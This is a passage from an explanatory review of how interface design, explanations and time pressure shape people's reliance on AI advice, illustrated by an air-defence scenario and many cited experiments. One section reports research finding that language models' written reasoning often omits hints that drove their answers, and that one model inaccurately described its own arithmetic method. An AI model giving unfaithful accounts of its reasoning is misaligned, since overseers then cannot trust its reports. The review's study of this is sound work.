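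Experienced people rely less on a machine's advice, but wrong advice can still mislead them. In the pathology experiment, each step up in experience (from 5–10 years to 10–15, say) was associated with a weight of advice about 0.06 lower, as much as the deadline added. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment tested the effect of wrong advice, not of time pressure.

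Few experiments combine experts, a deadline and AI, and even fewer add danger. *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* put emergency physicians under time pressure, but with written case descriptions and no AI. The study of pathologists is the closest match here, but Rosbach and colleagues say the pathologists' task has no immediate life-or-death consequences.

For a particular battery, the most useful missing number is how accurate the crew is without the AI in forty seconds, measured separately for each type of target. The AI imagined earlier was right about 95% of ballistic missiles and 55% of small drones. Suppose the crew alone is right about 70% of each. By the formula above, the AI would be right in about 89% of their disagreements over missiles and 34% of those over drones. The crew should then usually follow the AI on missiles and overrule it on drones,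 even though it has forty seconds in both cases.

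## Does an easy-to-use interface win more trust than the system deserves?

A crew may need to follow its AI on missiles but overrule it on small drones, where the AI is much less reliable. If the screen shows both labels in the same type and the same red, their appearance gives no sign of this difference. Designers value a clean screen like this because it is intuitive, meaning that people can use it correctly with little instruction or effort. It saves seconds that the crew badly needs, but it may also make the drone label more convincing than it should be.

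### Why a smooth interface is convincing

Operators rarely see a machine's error rate, so they judge the machine partly by what they can see. Hoff and Bashir's review lists a system's appearance, ease of use and communication style among the features that affect trust. One reason is that people tend to take ease of reading as a sign of truth. In a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, people were more likely to judge statements about the locations of cities true when the text colour was easy to read against the background. A familiar layout also gains trust by reminding readers of the reliable things they have seen in it before.

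A human-like manner can have a similar effect. In 2012, Pak and colleagues had younger and older adults answer questions about diabetes using either a plain decision aid or one with human features. The human features raised trust mainly among the younger adults, but affected how much both groups depended on the aid.

A polished interface might help a buyer choose between two products, because a manufacturer that takes care over the screen may also take care over the software behind it. But polish can't help an operator decide which of one product's labels to believe, because the battery's software draws every label the same way, whether it is right or wrong. In Lee and See's terms, a polished screen can raise the overall level of trust but doesn't improve its resolution.

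### Long answers and confident answers

Most of a chatbot's interface is its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wording on 301 people. Participants read a question and a language model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The experimenters chose questions across a wide range of difficulty, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

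On the multiple-choice questions, people who read the models' ordinary explanations thought the answers were much more reliable than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have put more confidence in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their own answers would have been higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations did not convey it.

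In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", about nine words in total. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at spotting wrong ones. People scored 54% at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference too small to mean anything. Long explanations also take time to read. At 240 words a minute, a crew with forty seconds would spend nearly 30 of them reading 115 words.

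People became less confident in an answer when the model said "I am not sure" and more confident when it said "I am sure." When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which this wording matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence followed the model's real accuracy more closely. Their answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, however, because most participants knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who has another source of information or who, like the operator at the battery, can hold fire.

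These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should reduce the overconfidence, but readers who can't tell right answers from wrong ones by their wording will miss the mistakes that remain.

A neutral tone can be more persuasive than a very confident one. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI's response and rate them again. The responses were hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("Undoubtedly"). On average, beliefs moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points after a hedged response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Neutral responses also made people more likely to change sides than hedged ones did, while emphatic responses had no such effect.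 Wu and colleagues observed that the language model they used left out hedges unless they asked for them, so its default tone was the most persuasive of the three.

More detail, such as extra facts, statistics and sources, also moved people further. But the AI in this experiment was always right about the factual claims, and people's accuracy on those rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. The experiment shows that tone and detail persuade people, but not that they cause over-reliance. Extra facts and sources can also be a good reason to change one's mind. Steyvers and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a problem, because many of the answers in their experiments were wrong and length still raised confidence. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also cites earlier work in which a confident tone raised trust in wrong answers. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), the response that people chose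 as the more trustworthy of two AI responses was not always the better one.

Developers might add a confidence rating to each answer, but people disagree about what the rating means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she would not have to. An operator at the battery who reads "high confidence" that way might skip the check that the rating was meant to inform.

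In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that confidence ratings and source labels affected trust only slightly, and that these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. That is somewhat reassuring for life-and-death decisions, but operators at a battery may not learn for hours, if ever, whether the system was right. Fuller explanations of how a system reached its answer might help, but they also add length and detail, which are persuasive in themselves.

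### What a clumsy interface costs

An awkward console would not make the crew more careful. Suppose an operator has 40 seconds to check six aircraft and must spend 15 seconds going through menus to see the height and route of each one. The operator can check only two and must trust the AI on the other four. If a single tap brings up the same information and reading it takes five seconds, the operator can check all six in 30 seconds and rely less on the AI.

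Clumsy software can also cause errors directly. In 2005, Koppel and colleagues reported that a hospital's computerised prescribing system made 22 types of medication error more likely. Staff could need up to 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita blame a poorly designed interface for the 2018 false alert that told people in Hawaii a ballistic missile was on its way. They say its drop-down menus did not clearly separate the options. The employee who sent the alert later said that he had mistaken a drill for a real attack, so the interface may not fully explain the error. But the state took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had no ready-made message for a false alarm.

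Even a plain recommendation can be misread. In about a tenth of the trials run by Wu and colleagues, people were wrong about which side the AI had taken. In three quarters of those cases, their beliefs moved away from the AI's actual position, compared with 13% of the other cases. An operator who misreads "not hostile" as "hostile" may believe they are following the system, even though a log would record that they overruled it.

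Operators may also stop using a good system because it takes too much effort to use. In *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (1993), Alex Kirlik analysed aids such as autopilots, which relieve people of one task but have to be programmed, switched on and switched off. He showed that if this takes enough time and attention, a person with several other tasks can be right not to use the aid. Suppose the battery's AI raises accuracy on drones from 65% to 70% but takes ten of the crew's forty seconds to consult. The crew may reasonably prefer to spend those ten seconds looking at the radar. Their commander might attribute this to algorithm aversion and order more training, when a menu that was quicker to use would have solved the problem.

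### Easy to operate, easy to accept

The problem is treating ease as one property. Controls are easy to operate if a person can carry out any decision, including a refusal, quickly and without slips. A recommendation is easy to accept if acting on it takes little thought or effort. Suppose a console lets the operator fire with one press but requires four presses and a typed reason to reject a label. The console would score very well on a test of how quickly crews can engage a target, but an operator with six seconds left would have time only to agree or do nothing.

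Some changes to Tesla's Autopilot show that designers can make a system easier to use and also guard against too much trust. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote that he had become so comfortable with Autopilot that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. The US road-safety regulator later concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a role. As Kahn and colleagues recount, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software. The update made the steering feature simpler to switch on and off, but also added checks when a driver turned it on, made the warnings more prominent and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. It isn't clear how well this worked, and the regulator opened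 a new investigation the following April.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, analysed the military version of the problem in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She used a scale of automation on which the computer takes over more of the decision at each higher level. At the low end, it offers the person a full set of options. At higher levels, it narrows the options to a few, then suggests just one, then carries out its suggestion if the person approves. Above those levels, it acts unless the person objects within a set time.

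At the battery, a display low on the scale might show six aircraft with their heights, speeds and routes. One in the middle might put the most threatening aircraft at the top with "engage" beside it, and one near the top would start a ten-second countdown to launch. The operator can say no on all three displays. But the ranked list draws attention away from the other five aircraft, and a hurried operator may not think to ask again for identification if the menu doesn't offer it. With the countdown, the system fires if the operator takes more than ten seconds to decide.

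Cummings argued that ready-made solutions from a computer encourage automation bias, especially when time is short. She therefore advised against high levels of automation for military command and control, where conditions keep changing and no decision aid is perfectly reliable. Her argument is convincing for drones, on which the battery's AI is right only 55% of the time. It is weaker for ballistic missiles, where reviewing a full set of options could use up the forty seconds and the AI's single suggestion is right 95% of the time. How strongly a display should steer the operator depends on how often its suggestions are right.

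### What Airbus and Boeing pilots learn to expect

Pilots learn what to expect of automation partly from how the controls respond, which differs between Airbus and Boeing aircraft. Suppose a pilot sees a hillside ahead and pulls the nose up as hard as possible. Pulling up too far would stall the aircraft, meaning the wings lose lift and it starts to fall. In an Airbus, the computer normally stops the aircraft short of the stall however hard the pilot pulls. In a Boeing, the controls warn the pilot but allow them to go further. Kahn and colleagues call these hard and soft limits.

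An Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back and let the computer find the limit, while a Boeing pilot has to find it with the help of warnings but can expect the aircraft to do what the controls command. Each expectation is dangerous in the other maker's aircraft, which may be one reason some airlines fly only one make. Both manufacturers have good safety records, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach can work if the maker applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. The worst accidents happened when an aircraft stopped behaving as its pilots had learned to expect.

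Boeing departed from its own approach with the 737 MAX by adding MCAS, software that was meant to help prevent stalls and could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Pilots could override it, in line with Boeing's philosophy of giving them final authority, but Boeing had not told them enough about MCAS for them to understand what they had to override. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have, and two airliners crashed, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots' responses did not match those Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment.

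Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 after ice caused its speed readings to disagree. The autopilot switched itself off, and without reliable speeds the computer also stopped enforcing the hard limit that would normally have prevented a stall. The crew stalled the aircraft and did not recover it, despite repeated stall warnings among many other alerts. Nobody can know whether they were still counting on the computer to prevent a stall, but it had provided that protection on almost every flight they had made. Some critics argued afterwards that so much protection had left pilots with too little practice flying without it.

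The two accidents suggest that a machine which has been easy to predict for years needs to make it very obvious when its behaviour changes. Neither accident supports making controls harder to use. If jamming degrades the radar at the battery, an unchanged screen encourages the operator to trust it as much as before.

### The report on the Chinese ship

A familiar format helped a false claim pass through the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The claim, made in an intelligence report, was that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept the ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) made the story public when CNN published it in September. The article relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's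 request for comment.

According to Ynetnews' retelling of CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that commanders treated it as accurate. Four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, and two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*; military aircraft were already in the air.

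The format hid that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Readers also had reason to assume that an analyst had weighed the evidence, as normally happens with such reports. They would probably have asked more questions if the same claim had been pasted into an email as a chatbot's answer.

Readers once had good reason to trust a properly formatted report. Suppose that when people wrote every report themselves, 90% of sound findings made it into a proper report, but only 30% of unsound ones did, because writing them up exposed the gaps. Since sound findings were three times as likely to appear in that format, a reader who initially gave a finding a 50% chance of being sound could reasonably raise that to 75% on seeing it in a proper report. If AI can format anything in seconds, sound and unsound findings are equally likely to appear that way, and the reader should stay at 50%. But the report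 looks the same as before, so the reader has no obvious reason to stop raising the estimate to 75%.

Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The military called the operation off. Ynetnews, Hindustan Times and The Maritime Executive do not say why officials took a second look. The prospect of boarding a Chinese ship may have prompted it, but this is a guess. According to Ynetnews, officials discovered the use of AI only after they had started checking, so a warning about AI probably did not prompt the check. They also had far more time than an air-defence crew, since a boarding takes much longer to prepare than a missile launch.

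CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon has promoted its own platform, GenAI.mil, for formatting documents, but The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that it isn't clear whether the analyst used it. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says there is no public information about what checks the report went through before it circulated. Officials told CNN that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it, and one source said that this was not the first such error.

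## Does showing how the system reached its answer help people judge it?

The commanders who moved to intercept the Chinese ship could not tell from the report that a chatbot had identified its cargo. A line naming the source might have led them to check the claim sooner. This is the usual argument for transparency, which means an interface that shows what the system is doing and why, its level of confidence, and where its information came from. In experiments, showing people more of this information has often made them more willing to accept correct advice, but it has been much less reliable at helping them reject wrong advice.

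### Seven kinds of transparency

Designers use the word "transparency" for at least seven kinds of information. Suppose the battery's AI has labelled a small drone hostile. The console could add any of these:

| Kind | What the console might show |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Built to identify missiles and aircraft, with small drones added later |
| Current action | Tracking six objects and rechecking number four |
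| Reasoning | Hostile because it is flying low, straight at the city, with no identification signal |
| Confidence | 62% sure |
| Forecast | Reaches the city in 90 seconds |
| Data sources | Radar only, no camera image |
| Past record | Right about 55% of small drones |

The purpose and the past record are the same for every small drone, so they can warn the crew to be wary of drone labels in general but can't help identify the wrong ones. The reasoning, the confidence and the data sources can differ from one drone to the next, so they might help the crew spot wrong labels. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives an example from a model that Lyons proposed in 2013. A robot combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can discount the robot's findings if an enemy has tampered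 with the sensors.

### Chen's three levels

Most military studies use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The model sorts what an interface should show into three levels, adapted from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people first notice what is around them, then understand what it means, then predict what will happen next. In the paper, "agent" means software that plans or acts with some independence.

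Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and what it proposes to do. One prototype screen for controlling unmanned vehicles shows the agent's proposed route as a dashed line on a map, and the line turns solid once the operator confirms the route.

Level 2 shows why the agent chose as it did. For example, the screen might show several vehicles that could go to a target. The sooner a vehicle can arrive, the larger its icon, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle's equipment suits the mission. The operator can see at a glance why the agent didn't choose the closest vehicle.

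Level 3 is what the agent expects to happen, including the chance of success and how uncertain the forecast is. For example, a map might show a vehicle's projected path with a wide margin around it when the agent is unsure that the vehicle can stay on that path.

The levels don't correspond exactly to the seven kinds of information. Level 3 includes forecasts, confidence and limitations, so a finding that "level 3 helped" doesn't show which of them made the difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. At the battery, this would mean showing "engage number four" and "reaches the city in 90 seconds". The crew could act on that quickly, but neither line would help them notice that number four was a civilian drone. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested Chen and colleagues' suggestion.

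Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to always raise trust, because trust should fall if transparency reveals that a system is unreliable. They also warn that people misread probabilities near 0% or 100%. A rise in confidence from 95% to 99% looks slight, but it means the system is wrong once in a hundred times instead of once in twenty.

### Supervising unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested these ideas on people playing the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second. Everyone completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed only the plans, the middle one added the agent's reasoning, and the highest also added its uncertainty, with remarks such as "It is uncertain how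 fog will affect speed". In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the second plan the correct choice instead of the recommended one.

| | Plans only | Plans and reasoning | Plans, reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation when it was right | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected it when it was wrong | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Right overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |

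The first two rows use figures from Bhaskara's review, and the last is derived from them. Operators who accepted every recommendation would have scored 62.5%, so the operators did better than the agent even with the least detailed display, and much better with the most detailed one. Their workload and response times did not rise.

This is about the best result that transparency has produced, and the set-up probably helped. The reasoning on the screen was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The operators had also received messages about the commander's wishes and the state of the vehicles, which they could compare with the agent's reasoning.

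Bhaskara reviewed this experiment and four others and found that adding the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding further information often did not. In one of the other four, by Wright and colleagues, an agent recommended changes to a convoy's route. People accepted fewer incorrect recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When the screen also showed how old the fog report was, the improvement largely disappeared. The report's age should be useful, but nothing on the screen showed how to interpret it. Workload did not change in any of the three studies that measured it, and response times rose in only one experiment.

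Later experiments in Australia are less encouraging about wrong advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose the better of two unmanned vehicles in 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. A program called the Recommender, which was right 75% of the time, compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, adjusting for conditions such as rain. A fuller display showed these calculations as bar charts. When the Recommender had failed to account for rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the chart, so an attentive person could catch the mistake.

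The fuller display helped students, almost entirely by making them more willing to agree with the Recommender. They accepted 91% of its right recommendations with the fuller display and about 86% with the plain one, but rejected about the same share of wrong ones (73% and 72%). These rates put their overall accuracy at about 87% with the fuller display and 83% with the plain one. They also decided about a second faster with the fuller display and reported less workload. In practice trials without the Recommender, they had chosen correctly about 83% of the time and taken 14 seconds.

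Some of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Tatasciore and colleagues had told them, accurately, that these ratings meant the advice was right 90% and 60% of the time. Students rejected 74% of the wrong advice rated "somewhat" confident and 64% of the wrong advice rated "highly" confident. But they also rejected more right advice when the rating was lower, and overall they did no better than students who saw no ratings. They might have done better to ignore the Recommender whenever it was only "somewhat" confident, since they were right more than 60% of the time on their own.

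*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, another experiment with this kind of task, found the same lopsided result. Greater transparency raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 94% but had no general effect on how often people rejected wrong advice. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds. With 12 seconds, people caught fewer of the program's errors, and the fuller display did not make up for the lost time.

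*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use the extra information better when they choose to see it. Participants could pick the plain or the fuller display for each mission, but their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. They picked the fuller one on 41% of missions, mostly those they found difficult. The fixed fuller display did not improve accuracy in this study either, although the team's experiments with the task do show an improvement when pooled.

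### When is an explanation worth checking?

An explanation is useful to an operator with forty seconds only if it saves as much time as it takes to read. According to a common argument, this requires that checking the explanation be faster than solving the problem from scratch, and that the explanation look different when the system is wrong.

Suppose the crew has 40 seconds to identify a drone, and doing so from the raw radar data takes 30. If the AI's reason is that the drone sends no identification signal, and the crew can confirm this in five seconds, they have time to check other evidence. If the explanation is a paragraph that takes 35 seconds to read and verify, they would do better to study the radar data. The paragraph might still be worth reading if it led to a better answer within the 40 seconds, or if the crew could not identify the drone without help.

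Bayes' rule shows why the second condition matters. The AI labels 55% of small drones correctly. If its reasons look sound for 90% of both its correct and its wrong labels, a crew that finds them sound should still put the chance that the label is correct at 55%. If they look sound for 90% of the correct labels but only 30% of the wrong ones, that chance rises to 79% when the reasons look sound and falls to 15% when they look doubtful.

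In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the way out of mazes with an AI's help, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard but not when it was easy. Showing the route through a hard maze can help people catch the AI's errors because a route takes far less time to check than to find, and a route to the wrong exit has to cross a wall somewhere.

The Recommender's bar charts also seem to meet both conditions. Comparing the symbols on the chart with those on the map is quicker than doing the sums, and the chart is visibly wrong when the program has made a mistake. Yet the charts did not help students reject more wrong advice. The two conditions may be necessary, but they are not sufficient, because people also have to do the checking, and a thorough-looking display can make them feel they don't need to. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision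 Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify the advice with a calculator in exchange for a small penalty. Those with the more transparent aid verified its advice less often, and their decisions were no more accurate.

### When reading the reasons takes longer than the task

Written reasons often take too much time. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether tutors had praised pupils effectively, for example by crediting effort rather than talent. GPT-4's verdicts were right on 80% of the items. Depending on the condition, participants saw the verdict alone, or with written reasoning, the relevant words highlighted, or both.

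People took about seven seconds to judge an item without AI, six or seven with only the AI's verdict, and 10 to 13 with either kind of explanation. The explanations slowed people down and did not significantly improve their accuracy. With AI help of any kind, people were right on 70% to 77% of the items. The AI was right more often than that, so they would have done better to accept every verdict.

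When GPT-4 got an item wrong, people also got it wrong about 72% of the time without written reasoning and 78% with it. Highlighting, the other kind of explanation, had no significant effect. People without any AI got about 53% of the same items wrong, so the AI did not cause all of these errors. Written reasoning also made people reject fewer correct verdicts. It seems to have made them more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, and the good and bad effects roughly cancelled out.

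*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further. In an Israeli experiment, giving people more detail closed the gap between how they treated AI and human sources. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good the AI is.

### When agreement proves nothing

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tests the second condition directly. In its experiment, 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that assessed both photographs and technical specifications. Some saw only the AI's combined verdict, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so participants could not use agreement to tell whether the verdict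 was right.

People who could see that the assessments agreed followed the verdict more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy, apparently because they made people follow the AI more. This helps when the AI is right three times out of four, but the gain would be much smaller if it were right only slightly more than half the time.

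The participants had reason to find agreement persuasive, because outside this experiment it is often good evidence. Suppose the battery has a radar and a camera that each identify 80% of objects correctly as hostile or harmless, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two agree, they are right 94% of the time. But if the camera's software starts from the radar's classification and rarely changes it, agreement adds very little, and the crew's confidence should stay close to 80%. The display could show the same two green ticks in either case. The crew needs to know how independent the two sources are, and a display that separates their advice may not show that.

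Ignoring disagreement between sources is harder to excuse, since for most systems it is a warning. The researchers propose showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

### Hotel reviews, money and a countdown

Pressure can change how an explanation works. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) combined three kinds of pressure with three kinds of explanation. Their 302 participants judged whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, following the same procedure as the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. As in that experiment, the AI was right on half of the reviews.

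Every participant judged three sets of reviews, each under a different kind of pressure. In one set, they earned 50 cents for each right answer. In another, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. In the third, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds, with a timer on the screen. One group saw no explanations. A second saw highlights on the words that had counted towards the system's verdict, including uninformative words such as "is". The third read a short explanation by ChatGPT, for example that a review was fake because it praised the hotel too much and mentioned no drawbacks.

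Haduong and Smith also used Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios, one for adopting correct advice and one for keeping correct first answers. The last two columns of the table compare each group with its own results under the simple bonus.

| | Bonus only | Bonus and penalty | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The standard for the two groups below | Adopted right advice about as often, kept fewer right answers | Adopted right advice about as often, kept fewer right answers |
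| Highlighted words | Adopted less right advice than the group without explanations | Adopted more right advice, kept right answers as often | Worse on both |
| ChatGPT's reasons | Better on both than the group without explanations | Worse on both | Worse on both, with the clearest drop |

In Haduong and Smith's experiment, ChatGPT's reasons worked best under the least pressure and lost most of their advantage when pressure increased. The financial penalty improved people's use of highlighting, perhaps because they took more care over something they had found confusing. With the penalty, participants spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, as designs that make people think first are meant to ensure, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. One reason may be that they received no feedback after the practice items. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, rewards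 combined with immediate feedback had made people override far more wrong answers.

The time limit did harm even though most people could have worked at their normal pace and still earned the bonus. People took about 20 seconds per review when timed and about 30 when not. Hurried people seem to have become worse at telling right advice from wrong. Haduong and Smith conclude instead that the countdown led people to rely more on the AI, and one participant did report simply going along with it on the timed reviews. But greater reliance would have raised the share of right advice that people adopted, and that share fell with both kinds of explanation.

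These results need some caution. Participants were right only about 52% of the time before the advice and 54% after it, so they had almost no knowledge to check an explanation against. Haduong and Smith also report that ChatGPT's reasons led to significantly higher accuracy than no explanation, but the accuracy figures they print are identical for all three groups. The finding that the same explanation can help in one condition and not in another is better supported than the size of any of these effects. None of this work involved experts or danger.

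### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A simpler program, not ChatGPT, judged whether each hotel review was genuine or fake. The experimenters then gave ChatGPT the verdict and asked for an explanation of fewer than 50 words. ChatGPT could have written one for either verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and ChatGPT's explanations had no connection with how the program reached its verdict. The Recommender's bar charts, by contrast, showed the sums behind its recommendation, including any mistakes.

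When a language model explains its own answer, it often leaves out something that influenced it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a particular answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, which is a problem because readers find long explanations convincing.

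Other researchers at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. The model got the right answer, but when asked how, it wrongly said it had used the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but they show that a model's fluent account of its reasoning is weak evidence of how it reasoned.

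Systems that combine several kinds of data have a similar problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* notes that models that work with both images and text sometimes largely disregard the image and answer mostly from the text. Suppose the battery's AI writes that the camera shows a warhead on the drone, but it based its label for the drone on an intelligence message predicting an attack that night. An operator who has read the same message would take the AI's explanation as a second, independent reason to fire, and would count the message twice.

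An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it contains something the operator can check. If the AI writes that the drone sends no identification signal, the operator can check for one, and the result is evidence about the drone even if the AI didn't use it to choose the label. For a single decision in forty seconds, having something to check may matter more than whether the explanation is faithful. Over a whole night, the operator also needs to know what the labels depend on. If they depend on the radar but the explanations keep mentioning the camera, the operator will have no reason to trust the labels less when radar jamming begins.

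## Which interface designs help people catch the machine's errors in time?

Explanations have seldom helped people reject bad advice. Other designs change when the advice appears, how much of the machine's confidence the operator sees, or which cases reach the operator, and several of these do help people catch errors. But most of the tests had no time limit, and a design that adds fifteen seconds to each decision could do more harm than good when a battery's crew has only forty seconds to decide.

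### Answering before seeing the advice

Suppose the battery's console hides the AI's label until the operator has pressed "hostile" or "harmless", then shows it and lets the operator change the answer. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts the habit of accepting the first plausible answer. Milder versions show the label after a delay, or only when the operator asks for it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or have to think of an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

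In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested all three versions on 199 people, with no time limit. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. The table shows how well they did at finding the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
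| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, though people with no AI did even better on those meals. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so forcing must have kept people from using some of the AI's good advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran the maze experiments, make this point in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022).

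Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Across all the designs, the more people liked and trusted the one they were using, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most from the forcing designs but liked them less than the ordinary display. Crews allowed to pick their favourite console would probably catch fewer of the AI's errors.

Forcing designs don't always work, even without a deadline. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of language models' roles in decisions, mentions work in which forcing made automation bias worse. But *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the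 US Army Research Laboratory, cites a finding by Kunar and colleagues that people searching images missed fewer targets when the computer's marks appeared only after they had searched unaided.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) tested the answer-first design under time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In their second experiment, 316 people played doctors, using a list of rules to choose medicine for sick aliens based on their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw a 60-second countdown for each alien, which turned red at zero but didn't cut them off.

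| | Seconds per puzzle | Followed wrong or second-best advice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countdown, advice first | 76 | 41% | 77% |
| No countdown, own answer first | 79 | 36% | 79% |
| Countdown, advice first | 41 | 59% | 74% |
| Countdown, own answer first | 55 | 44% | 76% |

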